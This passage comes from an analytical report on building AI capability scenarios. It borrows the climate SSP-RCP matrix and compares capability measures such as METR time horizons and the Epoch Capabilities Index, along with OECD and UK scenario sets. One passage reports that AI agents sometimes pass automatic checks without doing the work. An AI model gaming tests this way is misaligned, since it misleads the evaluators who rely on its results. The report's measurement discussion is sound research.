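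So although the rows and columns are defined separately, their probabilities are not independent. Suppose a forecaster gives SSP3 a 20% chance and a forcing of 2.6 W/m² a 25% chance. Multiplying the two gives a 5% chance to a combination that no model could produce. The forecaster needs the chance of 2.6 W/m² given SSP3, which is close to zero. For the overall chance of 2.6 W/m² to stay at 25%, it must be higher than 25% under some of the other SSPs.

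Many published studies, including the Baltic and Pearl River studies, use SSP-RCP combinations that the models did not reach. The Baltic study argued that RCP4.5 and RCP8.5 still differ little in the 2050s, and that thawing peat could raise concentrations above the level that human emissions alone would produce. O'Neill and colleagues accept such combinations in short-term studies and in studies that take only one element from an SSP, such as population. They also suggest developing indicators of whether a combination is consistent with the framework.

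### Ten years of use

O'Neill and colleagues counted 1,378 analyses published from 2014 to 2019 that used or developed the SSPs, of which 715 combined an SSP with an RCP. More than 890 used the SSPs' population figures, more than 780 used GDP, and about 580 used the narratives. Three IPCC special reports and a global assessment of biodiversity also used the framework. In fields including health, food and water, studies often concluded that how a society develops affects climate risk more than anything else. This would have been hard to show with the SRES, where each society came with its own emissions.

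These counts show that people used the framework, not that their results were right, and several of the reviewers had helped to design it. SSP2 accounted for 30% of the applications, while an even split across the five SSPs would have given it 20%. SSP2, named "Middle of the road", is the kind of obvious middle option that the RCP designers had avoided.

The review also lists what users still lacked. Local officials and companies often found a future without climate policy or climate damage unrealistic and did not want to plan around it. The review therefore called for extra baselines that included current policies and some damage, clearly labeled to prevent double counting. Few researchers had used SPAs for adaptation, because measures against floods or drought depend so much on the place. No SSP described rich countries that stop growing, and the set barely covered sudden shocks, including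 unexpectedly fast progress in AI. More than 300 researchers met in Austria two years later and still considered the matrix a strength, according to IIASA's *Forum on Scenarios for Climate and Societal Futures* (2022), but the limits of the design were becoming clearer.

Digital technology is almost absent from the SSPs, apart from one mention in the narrative for SSP5. In a 2024 commentary, Henrik Carlsen and co-authors argued that AI could affect every driver in the SSPs and quickly make today's scenarios obsolete, according to a summary by the Stockholm Environment Institute. *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Fan, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to fill part of this gap. It estimates how a United Nations index of digital services, infrastructure and skills varied with income per person, research spending and population in 62 countries from 2003 to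 2020, then applies that relationship to each SSP up to 2050. Under SSP3, 45% of the people in these countries would live where digital transformation is low or very low, compared with 5% in the most favourable pathway.

This method treats digital technology as a result of growth and population, so its projections can't show AI speeding up growth, which Carlsen and co-authors think might happen. The projections also can't predict a break in the trend, because they use a relationship estimated on data up to 2020. Fan and colleagues name generative AI and possible artificial general intelligence as sources of uncertainty about whether the trend will hold. Their projections are useful for comparing countries within an SSP, but they don't provide a capability path.

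### A matrix for AI

An AI matrix would put capability paths in the rows and social conditions in the columns, which might differ in how fast firms adopt AI and how well organisations defend themselves against attacks. Policy made specifically for AI would be the third part, and the test from Kriegler and colleagues works well for deciding what belongs in it. A rule that hospitals must keep their software up to date would apply even without AI, so it belongs to the social conditions. A rule that AI developers must refuse to help with hacking belongs to policy. A limit on the computing power used to train AI resembles an emissions target because it changes the row. It should stay out of the policy part for the same reason that Kriegler and colleagues took the global target out of the reduced SPA.

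The figures below are invented annual losses from cyberattacks, in billions of dollars.

| | Strong defences | Weak defences |
|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 10 | 20 |
| Rapid AI progress | 15 | 90 |

With strong defences, rapid progress adds $5 billion a year, and with weak defences it adds $70 billion. Reporting only one of these figures as "the cost of faster AI" would mislead readers, and if two studies assumed different defences without stating them, their results would seem to reflect a disagreement about AI. Separating social conditions and policy from AI progress is the part of the climate framework that transfers best. The forecasting study by Karger and colleagues specified only the level of AI progress, so each participant had to imagine the social conditions and policy.

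The analogy is weaker in the step from a row to its effects. Climate models use physical laws to calculate temperature and rainfall from RCP4.5 before anyone has chosen the social conditions, so all the columns can share one archive of model runs. No physical law connects "AI can finish a week-long software job" to a number of lost jobs or successful attacks. The outcome depends on what the system costs, who has access to it, what they want to do with it and who tries to stop them. A row in an AI matrix therefore can't produce shared results for all the columns by itself.

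Climate research has the same difficulty later in the causal chain, since no physical law turns rainfall into flood deaths either. Researchers who study such harms have still found the matrix useful. Economists and security specialists working on AI are in much the same position, and they could gain what impact researchers gained from the SSPs, a way to state their social assumptions and vary them one at a time. They should not expect the kind of shared result that climate modellers obtained from the RCPs.

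Designers of AI scenarios could not reuse the SSPs' variables either. Population and education change slowly, which suits scenarios that run to 2100, but they will hardly differ between two scenarios for 2030. To describe social conditions, AI scenarios need variables that can change within a few years, such as the share of firms using AI for a given task or the time it takes to repair a software flaw.

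The rows and columns of an AI matrix would also be harder to keep separate. Slow adoption leaves AI companies with less income to spend on chips, which makes rapid progress less likely. A frightening new capability may lead governments to regulate within months. Some cells would be as implausible as SSP3 with very low forcing. Climate researchers found the implausible cells in their matrix by running six integrated assessment models and seeing where the models failed. AI has few comparable models, so the designers of a matrix would have to judge most cells by argument.

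## Which quantity an AI capability scenario should specify

The rows of an AI matrix need a scale. AI has no measure as good as radiative forcing, but it has several imperfect ones.

### Four criteria

A linking variable for AI should meet four criteria.

1. Someone can measure it today, so every path starts from a known level.
2. It still separates better systems from worse ones far above today's level. A scale that runs out in 2027 can't describe 2030.
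3. Several causes can raise it. The designers then don't have to settle whether chips or algorithms will drive progress.
4. It tells a consuming model most of what it needs. An economist who knows the value should gain little from also knowing how developers built the system.

| Candidate | Measurable today | Room above today's level | Several causes | Use to a consuming model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
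| Training compute | Roughly | Unlimited | No, it is one of the causes | Low |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes | Only while harder tests exist | Yes | Low without a translation |
| METR's time horizon | Yes, up to a ceiling | Unlimited in principle | Yes | High for software, lower elsewhere |
| OECD capability indicators | By expert judgement | Ends at human level | Yes | Broad but coarse |
| Written task descriptions | By judgement | Unlimited | Yes | High if they are specific |
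| Speed-up of AI research | Only with a developer's help | Unlimited | Yes | High for AI forecasters, low for others |

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is fairly easy to project, because it depends on chips, electricity and money. But the same amount of compute yields more capability every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, in four years developers could match today's models with about 1/1,300 of the compute.

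The estimate is very uncertain. It rests on three families of Meta's LLaMA models, which gave central values of fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold falls a year, and the full range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall a year. Two scenarios with identical compute paths could therefore contain very different AI systems. Compute is more useful as a check on a scenario, since a path that needs more chips than factories can make is implausible.

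### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Any single benchmark makes a poor linking variable because models soon get nearly everything right, and the score can then barely register further improvement. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach this point, called saturation, within two years of release. A scenario for 2030 would outlast most of the benchmarks available when its designers wrote it.

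Ho and colleagues, most of whom work at Epoch AI, dealt with saturation by placing models and benchmarks on one scale:

**score = σ(α × (C − D))**

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise as capability grows. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty therefore scores 50%.

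On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 1.5 and an α of 2, models with capabilities of 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 score 50%, 88%, 98% and 99.8%. The last two models differ in capability as much as the first two, but their scores are nearly the same. On a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 3.5 and the same α, the last two models score 50% and 88%. Scores from models run on both benchmarks show how far apart the two difficulties are, so no model has to be run on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it keeps up to date and reports on a different scale.

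The index meets the first criterion well and the third completely, because it uses no information about compute or dates. It does less well on room to grow. Few models score well on the newest benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. The index also needs a steady supply of harder tests.

The index's main weakness is that a score of 160 is hard for an economist to use. Ho and colleagues admit that it is unclear what a given score means. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI capability has equal units as degrees Celsius do. If he is right, the index can rank systems, but a ten-point gain at one level may not be as big an improvement as a ten-point gain at another. The index therefore does not justify an economic model in which every point has the same effect.

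One remedy is to translate the index into something more concrete. Ho and colleagues matched their capability scores to METR's time horizons and found that:

**time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)**

GPT-5's capability of 2.65 on the original scale translates to a time horizon of about three hours. METR's estimates were 138 minutes on one set of tasks and 214 minutes on a larger one. The fit is good (R² = 0.85), but any fault in the time horizon also affects the translated figure.

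### The time horizon

METR expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs for it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 software and research tasks and timed professionals on most of them. In the shortest, people take a few seconds to pick out one type of file from a list of four. In one that takes about eight hours, they try to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. Kwa and colleagues gave the tasks to AI agents, about eight times each, and fitted a curve to each agent's results:

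**P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))**

Here t is how long the task takes a human, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. The curve has the same shape as Epoch's, but METR measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, while Epoch infers it from the models' scores.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 12 hours and β is 0.86, using natural logarithms. It succeeds on 89% of 1-hour tasks, 80% of 2.4-hour tasks and 36% of 24-hour tasks. The 12 hours measure how hard the work is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

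More compute, better algorithms or better tools can lengthen a horizon, so it meets the third criterion. It is also measured in a unit that employers and economists already use. But it applies to a particular kind of work and worker. METR's professionals were new to each project, like freelance contractors. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on some of METR's own software jobs as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio held generally, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of an experienced employee's time.

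Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure gives almost no information about whether AI will replace office workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and the human sample is small and biased. This objection applies more strongly to the horizon's level than to its growth rate. If METR's human times were all three times too long, every horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would not change. Kwa and colleagues also say they trust the trend more than the figure for any one model. A scenario needs both the level and the growth rate, because an employer cares how long a job the system can do in 2030, not only how fast that length has grown.

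### Two years at three doubling times

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of 228 tasks, and estimated doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Some of this change came from the tasks, since the old set had given 165 days for models released since 2023. A scenario that specifies a time horizon should therefore name the version of the test it uses.

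If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, its length after t days is:

**H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)**

H₀ is the starting horizon and d is the doubling time in days. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The table extrapolates from that estimate for two years, to February 2028, using 167 working hours per month. It is arithmetic on published trends, not a forecast.

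| Doubling time | Trend taken from | Doublings in two years | Horizon | In working months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | 8.2 | about 3,500 hours | 21 |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | 5.6 | about 570 hours | 3.4 |
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | 3.5 | about 140 hours | 0.8 |

The longest horizon is 25 times the shortest, although all three doubling times come from METR's work. The result also depends on the starting point. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. With a doubling time of 131 days, starting from the two ends of that interval leads to horizons of about 250 and 3,100 hours.

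These three rows all assume steady exponential growth, so a scenario set built on them would still need a path in which progress stalls.

### The measurement ceiling

In May 2026, METR added a notice to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. All the horizons in the table are far above 16 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks a model can do and others it can't, to set lower and upper limits on the model's ability. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few that could set an upper limit.

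The long tasks also have the least certain lengths. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest. Cheating adds to the uncertainty, because an agent sometimes passes the automatic check without doing the work, and METR's reviewers then have to decide how to score the run. METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depend on that decision.

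METR published a new round of measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It had raised the limit on the time horizons it can measure by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the main result, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is a doubling time of about 110 days, between the two faster rates in the table. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 1,200 hours in two years. Both reports are second-hand,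 and the change of tasks may again have moved the trend.

Even with a higher ceiling, the horizon may not apply to ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with what AI companies report about their own use of agents. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's data gave lengths 41 and 33 times as long, and he finds the gap is widening.

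Naam's comparison is also imperfect, because staff choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed the mix of tasks they give agents as the models improved, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If they now delegate harder tasks, the success rate understates progress. Even so, a gap of more than thirtyfold is too large for scenario designers to ignore. A path written in benchmark hours needs a stated conversion to hours of real work. Otherwise users will each invent their own, and their results won't be comparable.

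### Descriptions in words

The AI capability indicators that the OECD published in 2025 cover a wider range of abilities than a software benchmark does. They rate AI from level 1 to level 5 in nine areas of human ability, including language, social interaction, vision and handling objects, so they would be more useful to an economist studying nursing or warehouse work. However, level 5 corresponds to human ability, so the scale cannot describe anything beyond it, and AI could improve a great deal within one level without its rating changing.

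Other designers describe in words what AI can do. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) defines three levels of capability for 2030. At the lowest level, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. At the middle level, it matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and at the highest, it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. Verbal descriptions have no ceiling, need no conversion, and can include work that no benchmark covers.

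Two readers checking which level AI has reached may disagree because they count different cognitive tasks. More specific wording helps, such as "Given a written brief and no further help, the system completes a five-day software job to a standard the client accepts, four times out of five, for less than a contractor would charge." Tests could settle whether a system does this, and an economist could use the sentence directly, but it covers only one job.

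### The speed-up of AI research

Some forecasters care most about how much AI accelerates AI research, because that affects everything after it. METR studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR judged overall that progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3) and that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

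Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

A scenario also needs to define what speeds up. Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but the measured pace of progress only doubled. A scenario with an undefined "tenfold speed-up" could therefore describe either a company much like Anthropic today or one that makes a decade of progress in a year.

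Even a well-defined speed-up measures how fast AI is improving, not what it can do, so an economist could not estimate job losses from it. A user could also count AI's help twice by doubling the speed of METR's trend, if AI already helped to shorten that trend's doubling time to 89 days. A scenario should therefore give the speed-up as an explanation of the capability path, not as an adjustment to it.

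### Uneven capability

All the single-number measures hide differences between kinds of work. Suppose System A passes 90% of software tests and 30% of hacking tests, while System B passes 60% of each. Both average 60%, but a security specialist would worry much more about System B, and a software company would rather use System A. The ECI weights its benchmarks in a more complicated way, but two systems with different strengths can still get the same score.

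Such differences exist in real systems. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse on a benchmark that involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

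The gap is especially wide for work that a computer can't check automatically. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. A scenario that extended the software trend to every office job would assume that this gap closes.

A scenario could replace the single index with a short list of scores for domains such as software, hacking, biology, persuasion and physical work. Users could then take the score that matters to them. However, this increases the number of possible scenarios. Five domains with three levels each give 243 combinations, many of which make little sense, such as a system that is excellent at hacking but can barely program.

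A single number is still useful because abilities tend to improve together. In Ho and colleagues' data, a single capability score predicted results fairly well on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, with an average R² of 0.81. Designers could use one headline path, such as the time horizon for software, and state for each scenario how far a few other domains are ahead of or behind it. The headline path would rank the scenarios, and the domain levels would give a security specialist or a labour economist the figures they need. Where no good test exists, a written description of a task can replace the score. Two scenarios could also share a headline path and differ only in hacking skill, which would let a risk assessor see how much that skill matters.

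### What else the scenario has to fix

An agent's horizon depends on the success rate required. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. In the example above, an agent's horizon was 12 hours at 50% and 2.4 hours at 80%. If the same curve held up to 99%, its horizon there would be about three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks to measure them accurately. An employer who can check the work easily might accept 50%, while a hospital might need far more than 99%.

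The same average success rate can also reflect different patterns of success across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that can tell which tasks belong to the first third can safely hand them to the model, which it could not do if the model had an even chance of success on every task.

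The scenario also has to specify the system's price. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to measure the budget below which an AI agent is better value than a person. METR used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Across six AI models, the break-even budget ranged from $0 to $3,300, so people were still cheaper for larger projects. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent time a day, at list prices. Few employers would spend that much on each worker, so without a price an economist can't tell whether firms would use the system.

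Access determines who can use the capability. A system open only to a few vetted companies has different effects from one that anyone can download and modify. The Government Office for Science separates access from capability and adoption, which suits a shared scenario. The scenario's designers can specify who can obtain the system and at what price, and each model that uses the scenario can then estimate who actually uses the system.

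Finally, every path needs to specify whether its dates refer to when the developer first has a system or when customers can buy it. When METR studied Anthropic's three strongest models, Anthropic had not yet released them, but its own researchers were already using them. A labour economist needs the release date, but someone assessing the risk of theft or misuse inside a company needs the earlier date.

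## How AI scenario sets have been built

After choosing a scale for AI capability, designers must decide how many paths to draw on it and what else each scenario should specify. If a scenario specifies only capability, designers mostly need to choose a few rates of progress. Many also want to specify who controls the strongest systems, how far governments cooperate or how many people lose their jobs. The number of possible combinations then grows quickly, so they need a method for choosing among them.

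### Crossing two axes

The simplest method uses two factors. The designers list everything that might shape the future, pick the two factors that seem both important and hard to predict, and draw them as axes. The ends of the axes give four combinations, and the designers write a story for each. One axis might be the speed of AI progress, slow or fast, and the other access to the best systems, limited to a few companies or open to everyone.

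The set includes all four combinations, so a user can change one factor while holding the other constant. For example, a security specialist can compare slow and fast progress under limited access, then under open access.

The method leaves every other factor to the writer's imagination, and it works badly if the two factors depend on each other. For example, if fast progress costs so much that only two companies can afford it, a story that combines fast progress with open access will be hard to write convincingly. The Government Office for Science therefore advises in its glossary that axes should be independent.

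### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis can handle more than two factors.

1. List the factors.
2. Give each factor a few possible states.
3. Write out every combination of states.
4. Compare the states two at a time and mark the pairs that could not occur together.
5. Delete every combination that contains a marked pair, and choose a handful from the rest.

The Government Office for Science used this method in 2023 for the first version of its AI scenarios. That version had five factors with two extreme states each, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Checking the states against one another left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

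The Centre for Future Generations started from nine factors, each of which either happens or doesn't. That gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations, too many to read one by one. But nine factors form only 36 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of states, so checking every pair takes 144 judgements. Marking one pair of states as impossible rules out 128 of the 512 combinations.

A single judgement can therefore remove a quarter of the futures. For example, the centre deleted every combination in which the United States and China race for AI supremacy while AI still cannot substantially speed up AI research. It reasoned that AI would probably not become a national security priority without that speed-up. Someone could disagree with this political judgement, since governments might also race for AI that only helps them break codes or steer drones.

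The centre also deleted combinations that it considered possible but less useful to policymakers. It left out futures with powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but no large-scale misuse, and says their likelihood was not the reason. (The settings printed beside this explanation describe the opposite case, apparently by mistake.) Such a deletion is harmless if the stories are only meant to provoke discussion. But it would badly mislead a risk assessor who used them to estimate how often open-weight models lead to misuse, because every remaining story with powerful open-weight models includes large-scale misuse.

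### Cross-impact balance

Morphological analysis treats a pair of states as either possible or impossible. Cross-impact balance instead scores how strongly each state promotes or hinders the others and adds up the scores, so it can reject a combination even when no single pair looks wrong.

The example below has three factors with two states each: AI progress (fast or slow), investment in chips (high or low) and regulation of AI (strict or light). The scores are invented and use a scale from −3 (strong discouragement) to +3 (strong encouragement).

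| If this is the case | Push towards fast progress | Push towards high investment | Push towards strict regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | | +2 | +2 |
| Slow progress | | −2 | −2 |
| High investment | +2 | | −1 |
| Low investment | −2 | | +1 |
| Strict regulation | −1 | −1 | |
| Light regulation | +1 | +1 | |

High investment discourages strict regulation here because companies with more money at stake lobby harder. A negative total favours the opposite state, which in the first column is slow progress.

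A combination passes if the total for every factor favours the state that the combination gives it. The combination of fast progress, high investment and light regulation fails because of regulation. High investment and light regulation together push progress by +2 + 1 = +3, which favours fast progress. Fast progress and light regulation push investment by +3, which favours high investment. But fast progress and high investment push regulation by +2 − 1 = +1, which favours strict regulation.

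The table gives the totals for all eight combinations.

| Progress, investment, regulation | Progress total | Investment total | Regulation total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, high, strict | +1 | +1 | +1 | Passes |
| Fast, high, light | +3 | +3 | +1 | Fails on regulation |
| Fast, low, strict | −3 | +1 | +3 | Fails on progress and investment |
| Fast, low, light | −1 | +3 | +3 | Fails on all three |
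| Slow, high, strict | +1 | −3 | −3 | Fails on all three |
| Slow, high, light | +3 | −1 | −3 | Fails on progress and investment |
| Slow, low, strict | −3 | −3 | −1 | Fails on regulation |
| Slow, low, light | −1 | −1 | −1 | Passes |

A combination that fails the test can still occur. Fast progress, high investment and light regulation could last for years while lawmakers argue. Failing only indicates that something is pushing the world out of that state. The result also depends heavily on the scores. If the experts thought lobbying was stronger and changed the −1 for high investment to −3, the regulation total for fast progress and high investment would become −1. Light regulation would then pass and strict regulation would fail.

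The scenarios are also hard to use in a model, because the two combinations that pass the consistency check differ in all three factors. An economist who compares growth under them can't tell how much of the difference comes from AI progress and how much from investment or regulation. By requiring consistency, the designers removed the comparisons that would separate these causes. Climate researchers avoided this problem by keeping the rows and columns of their matrix separate and marking the cells that no model could reach.

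### A set that specifies capability alone

In February 2026 the OECD published a set of scenarios that differ mainly in the pace of AI progress. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four broad classes of scenario, in which progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. They reviewed evidence up to October 2025, interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, and had an OECD expert group review the drafts. They intend the set to be a baseline that governments can use to work out what AI might mean for their own policies.

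Hobbs and colleagues score each scenario on the OECD's nine capability indicators, where 5 is human level, and estimate time horizons at 50% success on seven kinds of task for mid-2030. The table shows scores for three of the indicators and time horizons for two of the kinds of task.

| Scenario | Language | Problem solving | Robotic intelligence | Software tasks | Finding things on websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
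| Progress stalls | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 hours | 4 minutes |
| Progress slows | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 days | 1 hour |
| Progress continues | 4 | 4 | 3 | 24 days | 14 days |
| Progress accelerates | 5 | 5 | 4 | over a month | over a month |

The task lengths come from simple rules. For software, Hobbs and colleagues start from a task length of 137 minutes that doubles every seven months. Under "stalls" it doubles once more and stops, and under "continues" it keeps doubling every seven months. Under "slows" each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and under "accelerates" each takes 10% less time. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, the time needed for n doublings is:

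**months = 7 × (rⁿ − 1) / (r − 1)**

At a constant pace, eight doublings take 56 months, roughly the time from late 2025 to mid-2030. With r = 1.3, four doublings take 43 months and the fifth takes another 20. With r = 0.9, eight doublings take only 40 months, and even an infinite number would fit into 70 months, so the formula breaks down within six years. Hobbs and colleagues stop at tasks of one month because they think the measure stops being useful there. They call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary". If each doubling took 30% less time than the one before, the accelerated scenario would arrive in 2027, and if each took 3% less, it might arrive in 2034.

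Eight doublings of 137 minutes give about 585 hours, or 24 days of 24 hours each. A person who works 167 hours a month would need three and a half months for such a task. An economist who read "24 days" as eight-hour working days would assume the AI system can do tasks only about a third as long as those in the scenario.

The lowest path was also out of date almost at once. It allows for four-hour software tasks in 2030, but METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in the same month as the OECD paper.

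The set is still the easiest of the three to use as an input, because it doesn't specify what happens in the rest of society. Hobbs and colleagues give several possible causes for each scenario. For example, progress might stall because of technical limits, a fall in investment or public caution. They add that a stall caused by technical limits could coincide with high investment and wide public acceptance. A labour economist can therefore combine the stall scenario with whatever assumptions about investment and adoption the study needs.

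Eight variants change some of the capability scores within a scenario. "Digital-Only AI", for example, has the same scores as "progress continues" except for vision and the two physical abilities, which are each one level lower. Running a labour model on both would show how much the estimated job losses depend on better robots. Some capabilities depend on each other. In "Forgetful AI", weak memory also lowers the scores for social interaction and problem solving, because people use memory for both.

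Two features limit what a model can do with the set. Hobbs and colleagues mostly describe AI in 2030 and give little detail on the years before. They point out that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then reach a plateau. Such a path might end at the same level as steady slow progress, but employers would have had the better systems for longer and might have replaced more workers. The set also has no probabilities and doesn't cover every possibility, so a model can't use it directly in the formula that combines scenarios into one overall estimate. The experts expected AI in 2030 to fall within "slows" and "continues", although all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

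### Sets that describe society as well

The Government Office for Science published its current set of AI scenarios in June 2026, working with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It wants departments to use the scenarios as a shared baseline and to test policies against them. It scores each of the five scenarios from 1 to 5 on six factors. A high score for access means many developers compete and the best systems are affordable, and a high score for job displacement means AI mainly replaces workers.

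| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what the designers think could happen by 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than in 2026, so the UK set has no equivalent of the OECD's stalled path.

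Slow Burn and Open Frontier share a capability level, as do Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, so each pair shows how differently things could turn out with equally capable AI. The effect of better AI is much harder to see because the highest capability score occurs only in Take-Off, which also has the lowest scores for security and cooperation and the highest for job displacement. No scenario shows what happens if AI becomes extremely capable and remains secure.

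The designers left out any new policy by the UK government, much as the SSPs leave out new climate policy, but they included other governments' policies. In Augmented Growth, for instance, the UK's allies have agreed on safety standards. Researchers can therefore use the scenario to test a British retraining scheme fairly, but not to estimate the benefit of international standards, because those are already in place.

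The Centre for Future Generations published its set in July 2025, also for policymakers. It began with 25 factors and kept nine that it judged to be distinct and roughly independent of one another. It removed some, such as a chip shortage or a public backlash, because they were mainly causes of other factors, and some because they were mainly effects. It removed job losses as an effect, for example, because they depend largely on how well AI systems work by themselves.

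Only two of the nine factors describe what AI can do at work. One is whether AI agents can reliably carry out ordinary office tasks of more than five steps, and the other is whether they can make AI research at least three times as fast. Two more concern safety methods, specifically whether developers can prevent large-scale misuse and whether they can make very advanced systems share their goals. The remaining five describe companies and governments, including how far the United States is ahead of China, whether the two are racing, and whether at least 20 countries have signed a binding safety agreement.

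The centre wrote five scenarios from the remaining combinations, each with two endings, with comments from 20 outside experts. The scenarios are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and some of their estimates run to 2032. Excluding job losses makes the set more useful to a labour economist than the UK set. But rivalry between governments is also partly an effect of AI, as the centre assumed when it deleted combinations with an arms race but no automated AI research. Its rule for choosing factors could therefore have excluded rivalry too.

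### The three sets compared

| | OECD set | UK set | Centre for Future Generations' set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2026 | June 2026 | July 2025 |
| Method | Evidence review, interviews, extrapolated trends | Morphological analysis in 2023, then revised with experts | Morphological analysis, then revised with experts |
| What varies | Nine kinds of capability | Six factors, one of them capability | Nine yes-or-no factors, two of them about what AI can do at work |
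| Horizon | 2030 | 2030, with a brief outlook to 2040 | Year by year, with estimates to 2032 |
| Intended use | Baseline for governments | Testing and developing UK policy | Helping policymakers to prepare |
| Is capability specified alone? | Yes | Only in an annex | No |
| Are there numbers? | Capability scores and task lengths | Scores from 1 to 5, few measurements | Training compute and one benchmark |
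| Are consequences written in? | Hardly any | Jobs, growth, security, conflict | Rivalry, treaties, misuse and, in one ending, war |
| Are there probabilities? | No | No | No |

All three sets range from slow or stalled progress to AI that outperforms people at most mental work. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people worked on more than one set. Hobbs and Docherty, who led the OECD paper, also contributed to the centre's scenarios, and Hobbs is among the experts thanked in the UK report. The OECD paper also has ties to the International AI Safety Report, a large review of research on AI risks. Hobbs and colleagues thank its writers for discussions and input, and they interviewed its chair, Yoshua Bengio.

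### Consequences written into the inputs

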